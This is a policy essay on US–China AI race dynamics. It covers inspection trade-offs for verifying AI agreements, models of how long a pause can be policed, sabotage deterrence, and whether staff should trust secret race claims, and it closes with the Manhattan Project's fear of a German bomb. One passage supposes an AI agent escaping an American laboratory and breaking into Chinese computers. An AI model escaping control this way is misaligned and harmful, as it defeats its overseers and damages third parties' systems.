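The left side is the reward a cheat expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain. With illustrative values of *S* = 4, *G* = 12, *k* = 0.2 and δ = 0.95, deterring an attempt that succeeds 10 per cent of the time requires a detection rate of about 16 per cent, rising to about 43 per cent if attempts succeed 20 per cent of the time. Monitoring therefore has to improve as secret development becomes quicker.

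The need to protect secrets limits how much inspection a state can safely allow. If deterring cheating requires more inspection than that, the states cannot reach a deal, even though both would be better off with one. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman test this against negotiations between the world wars and during the Cold War. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies. Civilian factories could switch to making military planes, so only intrusive inspection could have verified a limit on them, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had.

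The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows that better inspection methods can make a deal possible. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. Negotiators later agreed on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles made there. By then, the Soviet leadership had also decided that its generals were objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

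### What inspectors would see in a data centre

AI has some of the features that make this trade-off severe. Vaynman and Volpe observe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states want to limit the military uses without losing the civilian ones. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions, design weapons or train a more capable model. The table lists some likely consequences of inspecting these chips, inferred from how data centres work.

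| What inspectors examine | What they could confirm | What else they might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, chip deliveries and power use | Roughly how much computing power a state has | Which sites to attack, and how much capacity an attack would destroy |
| Connections between chips | Whether a site can carry out one very large training run | How the site works and where it is vulnerable |
| Records of what the chips have done | Whether a large training run took place | The pace of research, and perhaps who the military customers are |
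| Code, training data and weights | What the developers built and what it can do | Everything needed to copy the model |

The measure in the first row is the least intrusive, but it reveals little about what the chips are doing. The measure in the last row could settle most questions about a model, but no state would want a hostile government to have that access.

Some proposals would let inspectors check training records without the developer handing over a model. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that AI chips occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the weights they are training. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that a declared training run produced them. The checks would run on computers that both sides trusted, so the weights and data could stay confidential. Like the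 missile sensor, this method would check a narrow claim, but it would miss chips that inspectors did not know about.

Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that checks whether a state is complying and tells the other side only the result. Both sides would have to trust it to be competent and impartial, and not to leak. That may be difficult for AI, because few people outside the leading American and Chinese laboratories know enough to do the work, and many of those people have ties to one side.

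Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more optimistic about verification in *The Manhattan Trap*. They expect a project to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This is plausible if the project needs one enormous training run at a dedicated site, but less so if progress comes from thousands of experiments spread across ordinary data centres. Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 counts against their view, because METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

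### Why a pause gets harder to police

Inspection may be good enough when a pause begins but not two years later. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 once AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited ones.

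In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind the leader. If the leader stopped and the follower raced from the start, the follower would catch up in 12 months. It would learn a lot by copying the leader at first, but would have less to copy as the gap closed. If both states stop research but keep adding chips, the gap between their models stays the same, but the follower becomes able to close it faster. After an honest pause of 12 months, a follower that secretly resumed research would catch up in 8.6 months, and after 24 months in 5.7. Inspectors who took ten months to discover cheating would therefore find it before the follower caught up if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

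Gan then asks what monitoring both states would pay for. In his main example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each state, an unanswered secret advance is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. If a state caught cheating ends up in an open race, a detection probability of *P* deters cheating when

3.2(1 − *P*) + *P* ≤ 2.5,

which requires *P* to be at least about 32 per cent. The inspectors have to reach that probability before the follower can catch up, so they have to work faster as the pause goes on.

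| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Longest average time inspectors can take to find a secret advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

Each state gains only 1.5 from cooperating. At the assumed price, that is enough to fund inspectors who take 18 months on average to detect cheating, so the agreement can last until month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause would remain for a cheating state to catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the states would never agree to pause.

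More evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months at the start, and no agreement would be possible at the assumed price. Gan finds that states could extend a pause by also agreeing to do the same safety research and verify it. In the main example, this adds about six and a half months because it makes the agreement more valuable to keep.

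These dates depend on payoffs and prices that Gan chose for illustration, so they are not forecasts. The example also requires only that the expected losses from cheating outweigh the expected gains, and a state that cheated anyway would still have a 68 per cent chance of succeeding. Few governments would accept that risk from a rival if they thought their survival was at stake. But a follower that briefly overtook the leader would not necessarily win. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after resuming work, so the secret advance benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

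Gan counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the secrets it exposes, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. If the security a state lost with each increase in monitoring mattered as much to it as the money it spent, the effect would be the same as doubling the price, and the agreement would fail from the start. Methods that reveal less could therefore matter as much as cheaper ones.

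### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would use the threat of attack to prevent a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states will sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI. Each state would hold back for fear of sabotage. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covertly damaging a training run to bombing data centres.

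The threat of sabotage works only if each state can see its rival's progress in time to stop it. Nuclear deterrence depends less on early detection, because a state can retaliate after an unmistakable attack. A state relying on sabotage has to act before the dangerous system is finished, when the evidence is likely to be ambiguous. Even specialists who studied Anthropic's public statements closely underestimated how fast it was progressing in 2026. An intelligence service might know more, but the people running the project would be trying to mislead it.

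Sabotage also involves smaller losses for the attacker than invasion, so it is tempting on weaker evidence. In the earlier example, an attack that meant a loss of 2 for the attacker was worthwhile when the chance of a programme was above 20 per cent. If a cyberattack means a loss of only 0.2, it is worthwhile above 2 per cent. Each mistaken act of sabotage would probably do less harm than a mistaken war, unless the victim retaliated. Hendrycks and his colleagues recognise the danger of misreading a rival. They recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, and that AI verifiers confirm what a project is doing without revealing its code or classified material.

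Katzke and Futerman draw a different lesson from the same threat. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. A state that raced to build it would then face a significant risk of attack unless one of the following held:

- Its rivals did not understand how important superintelligence was.
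- It could keep the project secret.
- Its rivals believed that they could still win.

They think the scale of the project needed makes secrecy nearly impossible, but a state could still hide how far the project had got even if it couldn't hide that the project existed. That is probably the more dangerous situation, because rivals would know what to attack without knowing whether they needed to.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states, like Fudenberg and Koh's two firms, face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to race. This conclusion depends on the states sharing Katzke and Futerman's view of the danger. A government that expected to keep control of superintelligence and use it to dominate its rivals might prefer winning the race to mutual restraint.

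### What happened in 43 games

Simulation games give some idea of how people make these choices under pressure. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which players play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and AI companies, such as Alphabet and Baidu. The sessions ran from September 2020 to July 2024 and totalled almost 200 hours.

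Spying to steal model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in the games, and players often used cyberwarfare for the same purpose. Players reached agreements to slow progress and concentrate on safety, usually after governments intervened, but they still struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. Races often ended with the losing bloc using military action to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful AI. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate.

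The pattern fits the theory, but it is weak evidence about what governments would do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues based their findings on what the game's three senior facilitators remembered, although an independent specialist led the discussion. The facilitators did not compare games where players could see each other's progress with games where they couldn't, so the results cannot show how much secrecy contributed to the attacks. One aim of the game is to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI, and its rules reflect its designers' ideas about how AI might develop. Players also risk nothing by starting an imaginary war. The games are most useful for showing that people who know an agreement is in their interest may still cheat on it.

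### Whether ambiguity can protect a state

Uncertainty can also deter an attack. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but its enemies have to assume that it does. A government might hope to deter rivals in the same way by refusing to say what its AI can do, and a rival that feared an unknown cyberweapon might decide not to attack.

Ambiguity of this kind protects a state only if its rivals think the weapon may already be usable. If they think it is unfinished, the same doubt gives them a reason to attack soon. A state also cannot deter anyone with a weapon it hides completely, as the Soviet Union tried to hide its biological weapons programme. An AI project's most dangerous period would come before it was finished, when rivals could still stop it but could not tell how much time they had.

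Iraq is a common example of deliberate ambiguity. Postwar investigators concluded that Saddam had resisted inspection partly so that Iran would fear weapons he did not have. Coe and Vaynman disagree and think he was mainly protecting his regime from the United States. Even if the investigators were right, he could not make Iran unsure whether he had weapons without making the United States unsure too.

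The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which makes them much harder to attack than Iraq was. This is probably the best reason to doubt that suspicion about AI would lead to open war between them. Katzke and Futerman reply that a government might expect to keep a strike limited, especially if it used cyberweapons or conventional weapons. It might also consider retaliation a smaller risk than letting a rival make its nuclear weapons useless. That calculation would be desperate and would require far more confidence in the power of unfinished AI than governments have shown so far.

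### The American and Chinese arrangements of autumn 2026

The two governments have begun to talk about some of these dangers. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. In its statement a day later, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

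An incident channel could help prevent a mistaken attack. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into Chinese computers, American officials could explain that they had not ordered the break-in. But the channel would carry only messages, so Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe the explanation without inspections to help them.

On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). Because an intelligence chief will lead a body with that name, Chinese analysts might suspect that the United States has a secret programme to build superintelligence. The appointment does not show that such a programme exists, but American officials would struggle to disprove it without opening sites and records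 that they have good reasons to keep closed.

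## Being told there is a race without seeing the evidence

American officials would struggle to convince China that they have no secret programme to build superintelligence, and they might also struggle to convince their own engineers that China has one. For example, a spy might report that a Chinese laboratory is close to building superintelligence, and officials might tell American engineers to hurry without showing them the report. The report would be compartmented race information, meaning evidence of a race that leaders withhold from the people they ask to act on it.

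The engineers have to rely on what they are told about the race. Most people take a doctor's advice the same way, without reading the medical research, but they can ask a second doctor, who gains nothing by agreeing with the first. An engineer on a secret project may have nobody else to ask, and the person telling her about the race probably wants her to work faster.

### Five claims in one

A race claim has five parts, and each can be false even if the others are true.

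| Part of the claim | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| A rival programme exists | The rival never started one, or has ended it |
| It aims at the same thing | The rival wants better factories and services, not superintelligence |
| It is close | The rival is years behind |
| Its success would be worse than one's own | Both sides would lose control of the system, or both would abuse it |
| Hurrying would change the outcome | The rival copies whatever the leader builds, or speeds up in response |

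The parts need different kinds of evidence. A satellite picture of a data centre may help show that a programme exists, but it reveals little about what the programme is for. Tests of a rival's published models help show how close the rival is. Spies can contribute much less to the last two parts, which depend on political judgement, how likely each side is to lose control of its AI, and how the rival would respond.

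Suppose an engineer thinks each of the five parts has an 80 per cent chance of being true if the parts before it are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If her director proves that the rival programme exists, the chance rises only to 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

People often treat evidence for one part of a race claim as evidence for all of it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, commentators called it a "Sputnik moment" and American technology shares fell sharply. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that President Trump had been right to cancel his predecessor's safety rules. R1 was evidence of how close Chinese companies were to American ones, but it did not show that they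 were aiming for superintelligence or that dropping the rules would keep the United States ahead.

R1 was also weaker evidence of a close race than it seemed. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that later analysis found R1's performance was in line with existing trends, and that its reported training cost is disputed. Several analysts concluded that the United States should tighten its export controls, not speed up its own work.

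Formal models can also take parts of the claim for granted. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, and both have the same information and the same view of the benefits and risks. They are more likely to accelerate if being first is worth more than the added danger. The model is useful for comparing strategies, but it assumes that two competitors are pursuing one prize, so a director could not use it to show that a particular rival is competing.

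### How far a leader's word should move belief

Consider only whether the rival is close. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is, and then her director says, "We are in a race." By Bayes' rule, her new belief should be

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*),

where *p* is her earlier belief, *a* is the probability that the director would say this if the rival were close, and *b* is the probability that he would say it if the rival were not.

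The director would almost certainly mention a real race, so *a* might be 0.95. But talk of a race also helps him raise money and keep people working late, so *b* might be 0.80. The engineer's belief should then rise to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.56), or about 34 per cent. She has learned little, because he would probably have said the same thing without a race.

The director need not be lying for *b* to be high. He may believe weak reports because they suit him, or pass on a claim without having seen the evidence himself.

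Now suppose the engineer reads the evidence herself, and such evidence would appear with probability 0.9 if the rival were close and 0.1 if it were not. Her belief should rise from 30 to about 79 per cent. The table compares this with other things she might learn, starting from 30 per cent each time. All the probabilities are invented.

| What the engineer learns | Probability if the rival is close | Probability if it is not | Her new belief |
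|---|---|---|---|
| Her director says there is a race | 0.95 | 0.80 | 34% |
| Her director does not say so | 0.05 | 0.20 | 10% |
| Someone with no stake says so | 0.95 | 0.50 | 45% |
| Someone with no stake, who has corrected past mistakes, says so | 0.95 | 0.20 | 67% |
| She reads the evidence herself | 0.90 | 0.10 | 79% |

A speaker with no stake is more believable because he has less reason to make the claim when it is false. A speaker's record of corrections also helps because it shows that he changes what he says when the evidence changes. If a director has announced a race every year for ten years, whatever the rival was doing, his *b* is close to 1 and his latest announcement gives almost no evidence of a race.

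Testimony can be nearly as useful as seeing the evidence if it comes from independent readers who have access to that evidence. Suppose a sceptic reads the file and would endorse a sound claim nine times in ten but an unsound one only twice in ten. Her endorsement would raise the engineer's belief from 34 to about 70 per cent, but she has to judge the file for herself. If ten leaders each reached the director's conclusion independently, their agreement would raise the engineer's belief from 30 to about 70 per cent, but if all ten were repeating one briefing, it should stay at 34 per cent.

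These differences can change what the engineer ought to do. Suppose hurrying adds 10 percentage points to the risk of a disaster but, if the rival is close, cuts the risk of an equally bad defeat by 25 points. Hurrying is then worthwhile only if the chance that the rival is close exceeds 10/25, or 40 per cent. Seeing the evidence would raise her estimate above that threshold, while her director's word alone would not.

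### The case for deferring to people with access

Leaders often have good reasons to withhold the evidence. If only three people in a foreign laboratory know a test result, the laboratory can narrow its search for the spy to those three once the result is revealed. The United States might then lose its only warning of what the laboratory does next. Even a vague public statement can be dangerous if few people could have been the source.

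Raw intelligence is also hard to interpret. An analyst may know that a source has exaggerated before, or that a document describes a plan the rival has abandoned. An engineer who read the file for an hour could easily draw the wrong conclusion, so it can be rational for her to trust a specialist's judgement over her own. If she believed only what she had seen, she would sometimes dismiss a true warning, because some hidden programmes are real, as the Soviet biological weapons programme was.

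Waiting for public proof can also be a mistake, because a rival racing in secret would try to keep such proof hidden until it had won. If hurrying cut the risk of defeat by 60 percentage points instead of 25, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance that the rival was close exceeded 17 per cent. The engineer already put that chance at 30 per cent, so in that case she should hurry even if she gives her director's word no weight.

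This last argument is sound, but it depends more on the size of the stakes than on secret evidence. Leaders can mostly discuss openly whether a rival's victory would be so much worse and whether hurrying would prevent it. The need to protect sources is a good reason to withhold evidence of a programme's existence, purpose and progress, but not to refuse to discuss the rest of the claim.

### When deference is reasonable

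Staff can reasonably trust leaders about the secret parts of a race claim if the leaders make it likely that a false claim would be exposed. One way to do this is to give sceptics clearance to read the evidence. The sceptics should have doubted similar claims before, and their careers shouldn't depend on the project. They must also be free to tell staff whether they agree with the claim, because a sceptic who may speak only to the director gives staff no reason to change their minds.

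Leaders can also make predictions that could be proved wrong by a set date, such as "the rival will release a model as good as ours by June", rather than claims like "the rival is close", which are hard to disprove. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of such a release if the rival is close and a 10 per cent chance if it is not. After the director's announcement, the engineer put the chance that the rival was close at 34 per cent. If the model appears by June, her estimate should rise to about 80 per cent, and if not, it should fall to about 10 per cent. She would learn about as much as from reading the secret file, without leaders revealing their source. The prediction has to concern something staff can observe, though, or sceptics with clearance will have to check it for them.

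A duty to report changes in the evidence matters because people may work for years because of one briefing. If new intelligence shows that the rival has stopped, leaders who need the project to continue have a reason to say nothing. A rule could require them to repeat or withdraw the claim that there is a race every three months, with a sceptic confirming that they have read the latest evidence. Staff could then treat a missed report as a warning and would have better grounds for deciding whether to stay.

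Leaders should also say which parts of the claim the secret evidence supports. A director might say that he has strong evidence of a large foreign data centre, weak evidence of its purpose, and only his own opinion on whether hurrying would help. This reveals little about the source, but keeps listeners from assuming that the strong evidence also supports the opinion.

Hastings-Woodhouse considers how the US government could run a single national AGI project, without saying whether it should. She recommends that a separate intelligence body track rivals' progress, because the people building the AI might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. Wrongly believing that there is a race, or that it is close, could lead the project to take risks it would otherwise avoid.

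The body might sit in the Department of Defense. It would use public research on chip supplies and scientific output, and could help pay for more. It would also monitor data centres' electricity use, chip smuggling, the effects of export controls, and the most important Chinese organisations and researchers. Much of this work would not need secret sources, so it could publish some of its findings.

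Separation removes one incentive to exaggerate, but a defence office may have others, such as protecting its budget. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal is also mainly meant to keep the project's leaders from deceiving themselves. An engineer would benefit more directly if the body could tell staff its conclusions, and how confident it was in them, without going through the director.

### What American officials and companies say about China

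American claims about a race with China have grown more insistent since 2024, when a commission that advises Congress called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025 treated AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs. In June 2026, Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks said they were concerned that China was eroding America's lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*). Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

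These officials don't all mean the same thing by a race. Transformer reports that key members of the Biden administration feared AGI was imminent and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first, so they restricted China's access to advanced chips. Several of Trump's advisers reject the idea that AGI is near. For Sacks, winning means the world runs on American technology. He would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to build its own.

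A government's actions can show which race it believes it is in. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions. That policy makes sense if the race is for customers, but it is hard to explain if officials think China is about to overtake them in a race to superintelligence.

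Companies have used the race claim to ask for many things. OpenAI's submission on the action plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. People who stand to gain from the claim are more likely to make it whether or not it is true. They may still be right, and Transformer accepts that some of them sincerely believe what they say.

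American intelligence officials reportedly checked one such claim. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told them that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised by Kanchwala (2026) in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*. When they asked for evidence, he replied, "I've heard things." He promised proof but never supplied it. Officials found no sign of such a project, and one concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

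Their failure to find a project does not prove that there was none. But they checked the claim and found no support for it, and compartmentation normally prevents staff from making such a check. Andrew Marantz, one of the investigation's two reporters, said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that when Altman made comparisons with the Manhattan Project, he named China as the rival in discussions of national security and Google in discussions of business. Both were real competitors, but a speaker who always has a rival to name will say there is a race regardless of what any one rival is doing.

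### What China appears to be aiming for

China has large AI programmes, but the government's main plans suggest that they mostly do not aim at superintelligence. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and, according to Transformer, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". A large state project to build AGI would probably require pooling the country's computing power, and the government had made no concerted attempt to do so.

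Chinese companies have been more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI, though Transformer found that their companies spent a fraction of what Western competitors did. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November 2026, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression was that Chinese companies were starting to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence.

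The Chinese government's language has also become more competitive. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a senior official described AI as the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. Two months later, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The article did not call for a slowdown, and jacquesthibs cautions that it may not signal a change of policy. But it shows that an authoritative Party journal takes very advanced AI seriously, which the plans of 2025 and early 2026 did not make clear.

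### How close Chinese models are

The public has better evidence of how close Chinese companies are to American ones, because Chinese companies publish many of their models. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026. By mid-September, newer models had pushed it down to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Researchers in Chinese laboratories told Mint that they were still behind the Americans by months or more. Altman said Chinese companies were near the frontier in some areas and behind in others, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China's AI Rise 'Remarkable'*.

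These assessments broadly agree, even though they come from people with different interests, so Chinese companies' published models are probably close to American ones. But the assessments are a poor guide to unpublished models, because American companies have withheld their best models for months and Chinese companies could do the same. Rankings of general ability also don't show who is ahead in automating AI research, which matters most for a race to superintelligence.

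Part of China's progress may also depend on copying. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency said Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models by training on those models' answers (distillation). The agencies presumably had evidence they did not publish, so most readers have to take the finding on trust. If the finding is right, it supports the claim that China is close but weakens the case for hurrying, because a faster leader gives its followers better models to copy.

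### The dispute over whether the race is real

The best-known critic of the race claim is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025), he called the idea of an escalating AGI race powerful but misleading, because China was prioritizing long-term development. In a later essay, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

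Others think the danger is plain. *AI and Global Security* (2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a few companies and the other between the two superpowers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would realise how important AGI was and that the free world's survival was at stake. He later started a fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres, so he also gains if people believe him.

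Some of this disagreement is about what "race" means. Ó hÉigeartaigh denies that China is trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world, but he can accept that the two countries compete hard over chips, exports and military AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing in directions set partly by limited resources and partly by Beijing's priorities. Kimi K3's high ranking does not refute Ó hÉigeartaigh, because a Chinese model's capability does not show what the government wants.

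The facts are also disputed, and the evidence has shifted somewhat against him since he wrote. His account fits China's official plans, but by late 2026 Chinese companies were talking openly about AI that improves itself. Companies can start racing before their government does, as they did in the United States. Still, none of this public evidence shows a Chinese state programme to build superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues point out that AI development is not yet as secret as the nuclear arms race was. That is only moderately reassuring, because a well-hidden programme would leave few public signs.

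Secret intelligence might show whether such a programme exists, but it could not show whether a Chinese victory would be worse than an American one. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence would make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues consider this fear reasonable, but reply that an American monopoly could also help a domestic dictator. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it may matter little which country builds it first.

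They also doubt that an American lead would make the world safer. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States could use part of its lead to work on safety, as Bostrom had suggested a leading developer might. This assumes that China would not attack first and that the American government would choose to use the lead this way. An article in Lawfare argues that the race has no endpoint because countries developing military AI keep accumulating dangerous capabilities. It also argues that AI knowledge leaks and rivals copy it quickly.

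Acting on the claim could also make it true, because Chinese leaders may decide they have to join a race that American leaders announce. A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025 complained that the action plan's opening line about a race for dominance made it much harder to argue for safety measures in China. On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping again, Trump said they had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI. China's short record of the meeting gave few details, so an engineer who had been told for two years that China would never slow down still could not tell whether that had changed.

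## Three secret programmes whose members were told there was a race

Many of the physicists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the United States designed its first atomic bombs, had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In 1944, the physicists relied on the project's leaders to tell them if the threat changed. American nuclear strategists in the late 1950s and Soviet biologists in the 1970s and 1980s also worked hard because of what they had heard about a rival. Historians and former participants have since worked out how much of what each group had heard was true and, in two of the three cases, when the leaders could have known.

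### The fear of a German bomb

The fear was reasonable at first. Scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in 1938, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists. According to the Nuclear Museum, many people believed Germany might be as much as two years ahead. *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg’s last reactor experiment* (Park, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) notes that the German military took control of nuclear research when war broke out in 1939, nearly three years before the United States had an equivalent organisation. Until 1942, Americans mostly described their work as catching up.

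The fear peaked in mid-1942. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". The historian Alex Wellerstein notes on Restricted Data, a blog about nuclear secrecy, that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He assumed that German scientists were as clever and well informed as his own. The assumption was sensible, and he seems to have believed it, but it also helped him argue for a faster American programme.

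German scientists had seen the same possibilities at about the same time. But while the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They continued small-scale work on reactors, which can produce plutonium for a bomb.

Even that work was further from success than Heisenberg later claimed. His last experiment, in April 1945, fell short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, and he wrote afterwards that a little more uranium would probably have been enough. Park and colleagues measured surviving pieces of his uranium, reconstructed the rest from documents and simulated the reactor. They found that it would have needed about twice as much uranium and 2.2 times as much heavy water, which was more of each than Germany is thought to have had. German graphite was too impure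 to replace the heavy water. The researchers concluded that Germany could not have built a working reactor during the war, but nobody at Los Alamos could have known this in 1942.

### What the bomb's builders and Congress knew

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American programme, the Manhattan Project, strictly compartmentalised information. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy* describes how the colour of a worker's badge showed what he could know. Construction workers and junior engineers wore red or blue, and senior scientists wore white. The senior scientists generally knew that the aim was an atomic bomb, and at Los Alamos they could attend lectures by the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer,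 on the project's progress.

The scientists at Los Alamos knew a good deal about the bomb they were building, but much less about the German programme that was the reason for building it. Groves, who was responsible for finishing the bomb, controlled information about both projects. From late 1943 he was also responsible for finding out whether Germany was building a bomb, and had his own group studying enemy research.

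Congress knew little about the project. Patterson (1945), a senior War Department official, wrote in a memo that he and his colleagues had mentioned it "in a general way" to a House subcommittee in secret sessions when they asked for money. He added that members of Congress had heard a good deal about it from their constituents. In an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves said that, as far as he knew, Harry Truman learned nothing of the project until he became President in April 1945.

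One aim of the secrecy was to stop Germany from speeding up. Another was to surprise the enemy with the finished weapon, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, which adds that the project's leaders expected the Soviet Union, as well as Germany and Japan, to try to spy on them. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) recounts that several Soviet agents and sympathisers had penetrated the project, although the officials who wrote its internal history in 1944 thought their investigators had prevented any substantial loss of information. The project's security officers conducted more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014).

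### How the race with Germany faded

The project's leaders had no single moment of discovery. Wellerstein traces their growing doubts through letters and notes of meetings.

| Date | What the leaders knew or said |
|---|---|
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concluded that the German programme was going nowhere, and told the Americans |
| January 1944 | Groves agreed that a German atomic weapon was unlikely, but would not treat this as settled |
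| February 1944 | Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told selected members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy" |
| June 1944 | Stimson told some of the same people that the United States had been in a serious race early in the project |
| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of an American intelligence mission, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon |
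| Spring 1945 | The Allies captured the remaining German scientists, laboratories and materials |

The British had good evidence. They had a spy in German scientific publishing, they could follow Heisenberg's movements easily, and they saw no factories on the scale a bomb would need. Groves replied that reports of German uranium supplies and early German interest in the subject still had to be explained away. He had a point, because failing to see a programme doesn't prove there isn't one, and a German bomb, however unlikely, would have been a disaster. But he wanted proof that there was no German bomb, which was a much stricter standard than the project's leaders had used in 1942, when they believed in one without any intelligence.

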